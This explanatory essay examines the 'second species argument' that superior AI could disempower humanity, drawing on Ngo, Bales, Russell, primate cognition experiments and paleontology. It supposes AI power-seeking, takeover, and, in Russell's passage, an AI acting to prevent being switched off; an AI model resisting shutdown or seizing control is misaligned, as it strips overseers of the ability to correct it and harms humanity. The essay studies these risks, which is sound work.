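# Would humans lose power to AI that outperforms them, and would superiority at some tasks be enough?

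## What does the argument say, and what would it mean for humans to lose power?

The second species argument is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take from humans the dominant position they hold over other animals. The name comes from Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a long essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least about as well as people. Ngo argues that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. He expects AI systems to eventually outdo people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". If those systems do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to make a future worth having.

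The worry that machines will take power from humans dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, asked in a newspaper letter what creature would succeed man in the supremacy of the earth. In the letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, he answered that people were building their successors themselves. A self-regulating power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans, who would one day find themselves "the inferior race". The mathematician Alan Turing returned to the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a detailed modern case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The Economist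 ended its review of the book with a remark about "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites that remark as a classic piece of British understatement in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). In his book *Human Compatible*, also published in 2019, Russell named the worry the "gorilla problem", the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He wrote that gorillas have "essentially no future" beyond what humans "deign to allow", a line quoted in a Cato Institute review.

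### Ngo's four premises

Ngo breaks the argument into four claims. He thinks there is a significant chance that they will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent this.

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans, in the sense of being much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
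3. The goals will be misaligned with what people want.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Russell defines an agent broadly as "an entity that perceives and acts", which might include a thermostat. Ngo's argument depends on a narrower kind of agent, one that makes plans in pursuit of objectives and carries them out. Such a system is misaligned if its objectives conflict with what the people responsible for it intend, whether or not it is malicious.

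Ngo gives his reasons in the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*. He expects agency because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and because goals an AI learns on small problems will sometimes carry over to larger ones. He expects misalignment because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. AIs would gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination, though how much control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how people restrict them in use, and how well people cooperate.

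Ngo is most confident of superior intelligence, then of resulting control, then of misalignment, and least confident of agency. He judges each premise on the assumption that the ones before it in the list are true. In symbols, with P(4 | 1,2,3) standing for the probability of the fourth premise given the other three:

P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1,2,3) ≥ P(3 | 1,2) ≥ P(2 | 1)

The probability that the whole argument succeeds is the product of these four terms. Ngo gives no figures, but if the terms were, for illustration, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, in the order above, the product would be about 0.3, well below the smallest of them. So someone can think it likely that superintelligent, misaligned agents would win control and still think it unlikely that such agents will ever exist.

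Most interestingly, the ranking puts agency last. Ngo worries that his arguments about AI goals may anthropomorphize AI too much, but he also sees no clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so. The main reason to expect AGI to be a major event is human history, in which, he points out, intelligence came with a relentless drive to survive and thrive. If that drive was necessary, human history supports a conclusion about AI only to the extent that AI has something like it.

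### Shorter versions, and what they leave out

Ngo states the argument fairly carefully in four premises, but it more often circulates in a compressed form. One example is *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a wiki page from the research group AI Impacts by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential.) The page summarizes the argument in three steps: (1) humans dominate other animals primarily because of superior cognitive abilities; (2) therefore, if another "species" arrives with cognitive abilities superior to those of humans, humans will lose control over the future, and most of what would have made that future valuable will be lost; and (3) AI will be that species.

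None of the three steps gives a reason to think that AI would try to control anything. A system could be brilliant at every problem people give it and have no plans of its own. The argument also leaves out how ability would lead to control. People currently own the computers, write the laws and command the armies, but the "therefore" in the second step ignores this and rests on a single precedent, that of humans. The page's list of objections includes the counterexample that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them.

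AI Impacts later revised the wording in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. The first step is now that humans are dominant because of their "cognitive and coordination abilities", and the conclusion is only that AI will dominate humans, with no claim about how much value the future would lose. Motives are still absent from this argument, but they appear in a separate entry on the same list, the argument from "competent non-aligned agents". That argument is that people will build systems that pursue goals on their own, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to gain the power to achieve those goals. Ngo's version roughly combines the two entries, and it is the one worth testing because the species comparison by itself gives no reason to expect a conflict.

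The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument. His premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and his conclusion is "That's scary." In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) calls this "very far from airtight logic" but values it as an aid to intuition, along with the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. With one more sentence, he would perhaps add that if superintelligent AIs end up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, humans will not be able to stop them. This addition introduces the AIs' motives as a condition, but it doesn't explain why humans would be unable to stop them.

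### Better at everything, or only at the tasks that matter

"Superior cognitive abilities" can mean full or partial superiority. AI has full superiority if it outperforms humans at every task, and partial superiority if it outperforms them at some tasks but remains worse at others. It is easier to conclude that humans would lose power if we assume full superiority, since humans would have no remaining skill that an AI lacked. But that assumption is much harder to defend, and people who doubt that AI will ever master every task may dismiss the argument.

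Russell denies that the argument depends on that premise. He is answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who wrote that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are then not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans have power over them despite being worse at something important.

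Being better than humans at a single task can bring no power at all. Electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. This doesn't prove that superhuman AI is harmless, and Russell lists that familiar objection among arguments that "hardly merit refutation". But between a calculator's superiority at arithmetic and humans' broad superiority over chimpanzees, there must be some set of tasks at which being best is enough to gain power.

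Ngo's opening statement refers to that set as the tasks by which people keep control. We can call them key tasks, meaning tasks that give significant power when done at an advanced level. The usual candidates are research, strategy, hacking and persuasion. If "key" just means "sufficient for control", then the claim that an AI best at the key tasks would gain control is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The claim has content only if someone names the tasks in advance and gives independent grounds for thinking that they confer power.

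Bostrom tried to name the relevant abilities in his list of "cognitive superpowers". According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of that part of his book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so beating the best human hacker would not qualify. "Better than humans" is therefore ambiguous in a second way, since it can mean better than a person or better than all people working together with their tools. Evidence for the weaker claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the stronger one.

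Partial superiority could also be spread across several AI systems. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, considers this case in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), where systems that each outperform humans in a different domain cooperate to seize power. He thinks this depends on whether the systems can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether humans have anything to offer them as allies, and whether AIs have better ways of cooperating with one another than with people. He also considers AI that is strong enough in some respects to seize power but weak enough in others to still benefit from human labour. He thinks humans might lose power in that case too. The AI would have a reason to keep people working on the tasks left to them, but not necessarily to leave them in charge.

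### What losing power would involve

Power here means the ability to get what one wants across many situations, including when others resist. Bales separates this everyday notion into power-to, the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and power-over, the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not.

The difference matters because one person can gain power-to without making anyone else worse off. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can therefore do more, and the cured patients can do more too. Power-over is always held over somebody, though that person may be no worse off for it. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good.

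The standard reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and other resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal will want them. This is a claim about power-to, but the quick inference from "AI will gain power" to "humans will lose it" relies on the other meaning. Bales shows that the inference is invalid as it stands, because it needs a further premise to connect the two. AI systems might take resources that people need. They might find control over people useful, either for their labour or to prevent them from switching the system off or building a rival. Or they might reshape the world in ways that happen to leave people with less room to act.

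Bales distinguishes three senses in which humans could then lose power. Domination is illegitimate power over humans. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent lives, for example by getting food and shelter and forming relationships. Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. One of these can occur without another. In one of his scenarios, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Humans in that scenario are not incapacitated, but they have lost their influence over nearly everything that will ever happen.

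In the second species argument, disempowerment is the lasting loss, by nearly all humans, of the ability to decide how the future goes. This is closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, but "nearly all" makes it slightly wider. If one dictator used AI to rule everyone else permanently, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation, yet almost every person would have lost their say. Disempowerment could come through a takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human resistance or without human knowledge. Bales mentions other routes, including AI making the world too complex for people to understand or steer.

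Humans could lose power without anyone dying. Extinction would end human influence, and Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives it as an example of permanent disempowerment. Bales points out that losing influence also makes extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues would no longer make many of the decisions. But the two are distinct, and Butler already distinguished them in the oldest text in this tradition, a letter in which he supposed that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", well fed and probably better off than in his present wild state. He still ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

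Bales argues that how much power humans would lose depends heavily on the scope of the AI's goals. An AI that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for the whole of civilisation, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could use all of it. The AI's capability also matters. An AI that is too weak cannot gain power over people, while one that is strong enough may have no reason to control them, because it would gain nothing from their labour and their anger would not threaten it. Bales calls the range in between a "Goldilocks zone" and leaves open whether it exists. Even outside it, an AI with vast goals could take the resources that people live on.

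Bales closes with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern whether AI systems will have goals, how broad those goals will be, whether people can control them, and whether they encourage power-seeking. Three concern the means to power: whether these systems will be more capable than humans at the relevant tasks, whether they will outnumber humans, and whether humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power. The remaining three concern the Goldilocks zone, whether force would serve an AI better than trade, and whether AI would gain power in ways that deprive others. Radical disempowerment could happen even if some of these claims are false. Bales finds the case relatively strong if the strong assumptions of writers such as Bostrom hold, but he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and calls the matter unsettled. Considerable doubt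 therefore remains, even though he grants from the start that AI will seek and acquire substantial power.

### Why "species", and why the situation would be new

AI systems are software, so "species" is a metaphor for a population of them. A developer who has trained one model can run many copies at once, and Bales notes that such systems could come to outnumber people if companies build them into phones, computers and cars. It is unclear how to count them, since a thousand simultaneous conversations might be a thousand systems or one system with a thousand threads.

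Calling AIs one species can mislead readers about how united they would be. Copies of one model may share goals, while systems from rival developers may not. But humans ended up in control of the gorillas' future without acting together, as farmers, loggers and governments each pursued their own ends. Disagreement among AIs would therefore not be enough to make the comparison fail. Reproduction is a larger difference. Butler noted that his machines depended on people to reproduce, and thought the interests of machines and people were inseparable for as long as that lasted.

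Proponents call the prospect unprecedented, and it would be new for a non-human party to be able to out-plan human societies. Edoardo Campanella (2024) makes a broader claim, that humans would be dealing "for the first time" with a second highly intelligent species. Read literally, this is doubtful, because he counts octopuses as highly intelligent in the same passage and early humans shared the planet with Neanderthals. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks, but under human direction. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human champion, yet people decide when it plays, and its moves affect nothing outside the game. Russell uses AlphaGo to explain what changes when a superintelligent system acts in the world. He argues that people could no more "just switch it off" than they could beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. A superintelligent system with an objective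 would foresee that people might switch it off, and would take steps to prevent this because it could not achieve its objective while off.

In a 2013 talk at a London art gallery, Russell listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. They included a visit from a superior alien civilisation and the invention of superintelligent AI, which he thought comparable to the visit and much more likely. He asked the audience to imagine receiving a message from the aliens saying they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. "Pandemonium" would be too weak a word for the response. To illustrate how little humanity has responded to the prospect of superintelligent AI, Russell later wrote an imaginary email exchange in which humanity answers the aliens with an automatic out-of-office reply.

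Ngo uses this comparison to distinguish how likely the second species argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. People might doubt that the message was genuine, or that the aliens were hostile, and still have strong reason to prepare. He warns against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1 per cent, where he would suspect that the concepts themselves were confused. Carlsmith and Russell both note that the comparison fails in one respect, because people build AI. Aliens would arrive with their aims and abilities already set, whereas people choose whether to build an AI system, what to train it for and how much to let it do. Ngo's premise about control depends partly on those choices.

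## Why do humans, rather than other animals, control so much of the planet?

The second species argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals because humans are cleverer. AI Impacts describes this dominance in terms of land, saying that when people and other animals want the same land for different purposes, people usually get their way. That is easy to support, but it is less clear that cleverness is the cause. The cause matters because it determines which abilities an AI would need to gain the same kind of power over humans.

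### The size of the human lead

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the total weight of their living members. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the biomass of all mammals at about 1.1 billion tonnes, of which humans make up 36 per cent, livestock and pets 59 per cent, and wild mammals 5 per cent. The human figure comes from multiplying the 7.95 billion people alive in 2021 by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. Farmed pigs together weigh as much as all whales, dolphins and seals, and dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals.

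The figure for wild mammals is the least certain. Lior Greenspoon's team had global population counts for only about 6 per cent of land species and used a statistical model for the rest, although the counted species account for most of the weight. Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead and estimated 55 million tonnes for 158 species, more than double Greenspoon's estimate for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method implies unreasonably large animal populations. Even if the critics are right, wild mammals make up less than a tenth of the total.

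Most of the change is recent. The Caltech news release *Human dominance soars while wild biomass and movement decline* reports that the total weight of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million since 1850, while the total weight of humans has risen by roughly 700 per cent. Comparisons with the world before humans are much less certain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises media and campaign groups for largely ignoring that uncertainty.

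A species can have a large biomass without having power. Cattle make up 38 per cent of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans do, but they control nothing. There are so many of them because people want beef and milk. Biomass figures are evidence of human power only because human purposes explain most of them.

The other great apes, humans' closest living relatives, probably number fewer than a million altogether, against more than eight billion people. A draft status report, CITES's *Great apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), gives about 362,000 western lowland gorillas in 2013, with numbers falling by 2.7 per cent a year, and fewer than 5,000 eastern gorillas. Its estimates for the four chimpanzee subspecies add up to roughly 330,000 to 460,000. *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a lower range for chimpanzees, 172,000 to 300,000, down from around a million at the start of the twentieth century.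 There are also perhaps 20,000 bonobos and a little over 100,000 orangutans.

Few of the people responsible for this decline wanted to get rid of apes. *Future coexistence with great apes will require major changes*, by Mitani, Abwe and colleagues, lists the main threats as habitat loss, hunting and disease, some of which apes catch from humans. Conservationists and governments spent over a billion dollars on protecting orangutans between 2000 and 2019, but orangutan numbers still fell. Mountain gorillas are the exception, since their numbers have grown after some forty years of intensive conservation. The fighting in the Rwandan civil war of 1990 to 1994 killed only one of them. Mitani and colleagues think both armies stayed away from the gorillas' habitat because the winner would collect the income from gorilla tourism. Russell's gorilla problem is about humans ending up in a similar position,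 with their survival depending on their value to AI.

### What happens when apes and children take the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children the same 16 tasks, now called the Primate Cognition Test Battery. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden object, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that will work. Others were about other individuals, such as copying a solution after watching someone else find it. The sample of apes was the largest that comparative psychologists had ever tested, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*.

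The chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, did about as well as the children on the physical tasks. The children did far better than both ape species on most of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that Herrmann's team concluded the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis, the idea that larger brains bring faster learning and better memory in general. If that hypothesis were right, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

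Herrmann's team had a good reason to test toddlers. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees at reasoning about objects, but adults have had decades of instruction, so their scores would reflect what other people have taught them as well as what their brains can do. However, human brains continue to develop well after the age of two and a half, so equal scores at that age don't rule out an advantage in reasoning that appears later and owes little to teaching.

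The battery may also be too coarse to pick up differences in reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find the monkeys' results largely comparable to those of the apes, which have much larger brains. Ravens also do about as well as apes. If the tasks are missing a real difference between apes and monkeys, they might also miss one between children and apes, although apes may simply be no better than monkeys and ravens at these problems.

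The results of the social tasks also call for caution, because the demonstrators were human and only the children were learning from their own species. Chimpanzees are also more socially skilled than this comparison suggests. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which they look in advance towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object is hidden, and observations of them directing information at group members who lack it. Children do seem to be better than apes at social learning, but the difference is probably one of degree.

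A 2012 experiment by Lewis Dean and colleagues came closer to testing the ability that matters here, which is building on what others have worked out. They gave groups of nursery-school children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage required the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. Children reached the higher stages far more often than the other animals. The children who did well were the ones who received spoken instruction from others, copied them and were given a share of their rewards. The researchers saw this combination only in children. This correlation does not prove that teaching and sharing caused the success, but it fits the pattern in Herrmann's results.

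A third experiment tested memory. Numerals appear at scattered positions on a touchscreen and then turn into blank squares, in the hardest version after about a fifth of a second. The player has to touch the squares in ascending numerical order from memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had outscored university students, but Ayumu had practised a great deal and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that people who had practised the task matched Ayumu's accuracy.

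Scores on this kind of task also reflect more than memory. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a later study with two-digit numbers, chimpanzees did worse as the list grew even when the numerals stayed visible, so part of the difficulty was in ordering the numbers rather than remembering them. Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people therefore rests on weaker evidence than it appears to. But a tie still counts against the view that humans dominate because of all-round mental superiority, and it means that short-term memory for numbers does not explain their dominance.

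### Culture as the explanation

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers an explanation that fits these results. He argues that humans owe their power to accumulated culture rather than individual intelligence. People copy skills from one another, occasionally improve them, and pass them on. After many generations, a group has tools and techniques that no member could have invented alone, and often nobody in the group knows why they work.

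One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. On the way back, the last members of the party ran out of food at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers learned from them that a fern called nardoo was edible, and ate plenty of it. But they seem to have skipped steps in the local way of preparing it, which removes most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died. John King, the only one left, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had normal human intelligence and urgent reasons to use it, but they didn't know the full recipe.

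In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says that something about human minds seems "centrally important" to human power, but he means minds working with culture and technology that people inherit and add to. He concedes in a footnote that a single human, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If so, the inference from "humans are more intelligent" to "humans have power" holds only for groups of humans with a long history of learning.

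Simple arithmetic shows why copying could matter so much. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the previous one knew and adds a fixed amount *i* of new knowledge. The stock of knowledge then settles at the level where losses equal additions:

K = i / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the stock settles at twice what one generation invents. If r is 0.9, it settles at ten times, and if r is 0.99, at a hundred times. Two equally inventive species could therefore differ fiftyfold in what they know, purely because one copies more faithfully. Nobody has measured these numbers for humans or apes, and real knowledge does not come in equal units. But the model shows how a modest difference in social learning, of the kind Herrmann and Dean found, could turn into a very large difference in power.

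The growth in human biomass since 1850, to about eight times its earlier level, is further evidence for the cultural account. Human brains cannot have changed much in so few generations. Our World in Data attributes the growth of humans and livestock to fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and the clearing of land. So, over the last two centuries at least, human power grew almost entirely through knowledge, organisation and energy, while individual ability stayed roughly constant.

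Culture and individual intelligence are harder to separate over evolutionary time. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that where animals can learn a lot from each other, evolution favours brains that are good at learning, and that these brains are also better at solving problems alone. Two species are weak evidence for a general rule, since they may differ in other ways. But if the hypothesis is right, human culture partly created human intelligence, and the two should not be treated as competing explanations.

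### Elephants, mice and the possibility of a threshold

Intelligence alone doesn't bring dominance, since clever animals other than humans mostly don't dominate less clever ones. Elephants never came to dominate moths, and Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent.

Greater intelligence produces dominance only where interests conflict. Elephants, for example, have no reason to dominate moths, because the two hardly compete for anything. Human control also has limits. People can kill any particular mouse but have not managed to get rid of mice or clothes moths. Human dominance is most complete over large animals that breed slowly and need land that people want.

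The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a related objection in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom argues that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power, so a machine with a much larger advantage might gain far more. Davis points out that the much larger increase from the simplest animals to apes had no such effect. Bostrom expects the relation of a superintelligent computer to a person to be like that of a person to a mouse, but Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

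One explanation is that humans crossed a threshold. Extra intelligence may bring a species little power until it can accumulate knowledge across generations, and a great deal after that. A reader in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggests that human intelligence is only slightly above the level this requires. A simple model of copying can produce such a threshold. Suppose each generation retains a fraction *r* of existing knowledge and adds a fraction *g* of it, rather than a fixed amount, because old ideas help people find new ones. The stock of knowledge then shrinks if *r* + *g* is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. A small improvement in copying or inventing could therefore move a species from losing knowledge to accumulating it.

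Readers in that discussion also disagree about how much crossing the threshold did by itself. The same reader argues that the capabilities of humans 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a person with modern technology. Another objects that early humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees had not. Both observations fit the cultural account. Fire, clothing and stone tools were enough for people to spread into new climates, and the much greater power of modern societies came later, as the stock of knowledge grew.

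A threshold would explain why elephants and chimpanzees have not gained power comparable to ours, and why brains grew for a long period without bringing such power. But people proposed the threshold already knowing these facts, so explaining them is weaker support than predicting them would have been. Only one surviving species has crossed the threshold, so there is no second case to test the idea on.

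More importantly, the reply weakens the inference from animals to AI. It explains the gap between a species that accumulates knowledge and species that barely do, but an AI that accumulates knowledge would be on the same side of that threshold as humans. It might still get far ahead by learning or inventing faster. But the history of humans and apes gives no direct evidence about a contest between two parties that both accumulate knowledge, and it can't rule out Davis's suggestion that the more intelligent one might gain only a modest advantage. Expecting a gap like the one between humans and mice requires a separate argument about how fast AI would add to its knowledge, or about a further threshold above the human level.

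### What AI would need to have in common with humans

Humans gained control of the planet without being better than other animals at everything. Toddlers do about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks in Herrmann's battery, and even with practice, adults only match the chimpanzee Ayumu at remembering numerals. An AI could therefore take power from people while remaining worse than them at some things. This doesn't mean that any advantage would be enough, since ravens and pocket calculators also excel at some tasks but have not taken power. Humans gained their advantage by learning from others, cooperating, and building on stored knowledge, so it is more useful to compare AI with humans on those abilities.

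AI is well placed to learn from others. Developers train language models on a large share of what people have written down, so a new model starts with much of the knowledge that people collected over thousands of years. But it lacks what people never wrote down. The Yandruwandha learned to prepare nardoo by watching each other, and people probably learn a lot of practical skills in factories, laboratories and governments the same way.

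AI also has an advantage in storing and passing on what it has learned. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains, and easier to transfer information between. A surgeon needs years to train another surgeon, who will not learn everything the first one knows. Copying a trained model loses nothing, so r equals 1 in the formula above. Because copying adds no new knowledge, the growth of an AI's knowledge would depend on how much it discovers and whether its discoveries reach other copies. Other copies benefit from what one copy works out during a task only if it leaves a record they can use or someone retrains the model.

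People disagree about how much AI would gain from better cultural transmission. One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argues that if cultural transmission made humans powerful, then more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval might make AI very powerful, even without the superior general intelligence that Bostrom emphasises. Another replies that these are mostly hardware problems, and that AI needs better algorithms and theory instead. The exchange predates modern language models, and the first participant's argument now seems the stronger of the two, since training on the written record of human culture turned out to be an effective way to make AI systems more capable.

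Cooperation is the least certain of the three. The most powerful human actors have nearly always been groups, such as countries and companies, rather than individuals. Carlsmith expects that AI agents could form groups too, and he adds that an organisation made up entirely of AIs would not be limited by human abilities or guided by human values in the way human organisations are. But he also lists the role of groups as one reason the simple warning against building more intelligent agents might mislead. An AI that outperforms every individual human would still face organisations of thousands of people with money, equipment and a division of labour.

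Humans' position relative to AI differs greatly from that of chimpanzees relative to humans, because chimpanzees could not draw on human culture at all. People and AI systems share a single stock of knowledge, most of which people created, and people can learn from whatever an AI adds to it as long as the AI records its results in a form they can follow. Humans would end up as far behind as chimpanzees are only if AIs kept what they learned to themselves or produced it faster than people could understand and use it.

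## Does a stronger competitor usually displace the species already there?

Apes never had a stock of shared knowledge like that of humans, so their fate is weak evidence of how a closer contest would end. Some writers have looked instead for a general rule about competing species. The roboticist Hans Moravec states one in his book *Robot*: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) quotes the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*.

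Moravec writes that marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers, populated South America ten million years ago. After the Isthmus of Panama rose and joined the continent to North America, he says, northern mammals with "slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems" wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thinks superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market, where competing robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

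If this rule were true, an AI only slightly better than people at competing for resources would be enough to displace them, so the second species argument would need very few other premises.

### What happened in South America

Biologists call this meeting of animals the Great American Biotic Interchange. It began about ten million years ago, when a few animals crossed the water between North and South America, and peaked after the isthmus joined the continents roughly three million years ago. Moravec is right that the outcome was lopsided. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) in South America today descend from northern immigrants, while only 10 per cent of North American genera have southern ancestors.

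Such an outcome could have arisen even if northern mammals were not better competitors. They might have moved south more often, or split into more new genera once they arrived. Southern mammals might have died out for other reasons, or the north might have had more genera to begin with. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*, tested these explanations on nearly 20,000 fossil finds.

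They found that mammals crossed at about the same rate in both directions, relative to the number of genera on each continent, and that immigrants diversified about equally well on both. The continents differed in how many native genera went extinct. Between the late Miocene, which ended 5.3 million years ago, and the Pliocene that followed, the number of native genera fell by 52 per cent in South America and by 25 per cent in North America. South America had far fewer genera left to send by the Pleistocene, when most of the crossings took place.

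The order of events doesn't fit Moravec's account well. The number of immigrant genera in South America quadrupled in the Pleistocene, after the worst of the native losses. A few early arrivals could still have done a lot of damage, but Carrillo and colleagues also point to a cooler, drier climate and a meteorite that struck the Pampas about 3.3 million years ago as possible causes. In an interview, *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo said the extinctions were probably caused by some mix of climate, new predators and disease, and called the old story of less competitive southern mammals over-simplified. Most of the fossils come from the far south of the continent, so nobody knows whether the tropics lost as many animals.

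Moravec's pouched tigers are the best place to look for competition, because the northern cats and dogs that replaced them hunted similar prey. These native hunters belonged to the sparassodonts, a group closely related to marsupials, which included a sabre-toothed species weighing about 120 kilograms. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, estimated how fast sparassodont species appeared and disappeared. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago, and the group never recovered. Northern carnivores arrived between 9 and 3 million years ago, at least eight million years after the decline began. Tarquini and colleagues found no link between the number of northern carnivore species and the rate at which sparassodonts died out. They did find links with the variety of prey, the climate and the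 rise of the Andes, but correlations with so many things at once can't identify the cause.

*No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compared the climates in which the southern sabre-tooth and two northern ones lived. One northern species lived in a different climate. The other tolerated similar conditions, but nobody has found its remains in Argentina, the only place where the southern sabre-tooth lived. This is weak evidence alone, since the main comparison used only 28 fossils, but it agrees with the larger studies.

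The northern arrivals may well be to blame for the decline of South America's native hoofed animals, which were not marsupials. Carrillo and colleagues think predation explains this decline better than competition does. The natives had not evolved alongside northern carnivores, which may have been more efficient hunters because of their specialised teeth or larger brains. If so, the carnivores' superiority at hunting mattered, even though they were no good at eating grass. This makes a stronger case for partial superiority than Moravec's version does, since a newcomer that attacks a resident doesn't have to beat it at the resident's own way of life.

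### What the standard model predicts

"Superior competitor" needs a definition that doesn't depend on which species survives. If it just means the survivor, Moravec's rule is true of every case and predicts nothing. In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed a simple ecological model that separates a species' strength from its effect on its rival.

Let R be the number of residents and N the number of newcomers. Each species has a carrying capacity, K, which is the number its environment could support if the other species were absent. The populations change over time as follows:

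dR/dt = r₁R × (1 − (R + aN) / K₁)

dN/dt = r₂N × (1 − (N + bR) / K₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the two populations grow when resources are plentiful. The important terms are a and b. a is the number of residents that would use up as much of what residents need as one newcomer does, and b is the number of newcomers that would use up as much of what newcomers need as one resident does. Each population grows until its own size, plus its rival's size weighted by a or b, reaches its carrying capacity.

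Suppose the environment could support 100 residents or 120 newcomers, and each resident counts as 0.9 of a newcomer. A full population of residents then takes up only 90 of the 120 places open to newcomers, so newcomers can get in. What happens next depends on a. If each newcomer counts as one resident, 120 newcomers fill all 100 of the residents' places and more, and the residents die out. If each newcomer counts as only 0.6 of a resident, 120 newcomers fill just 72 of those places. Residents can recover whenever they become rare, and the two species settle at the numbers that satisfy both equations:

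R + 0.6N = 100 and N + 0.9R = 120, so R ≈ 61 and N ≈ 65

The newcomers' capacity is 120 in both cases, so strength alone doesn't determine the outcome. The cases differ in a, which measures how much the newcomers draw on the things residents need. At this capacity, the newcomers eliminate the residents only if a is above 100/120, or about 0.83.

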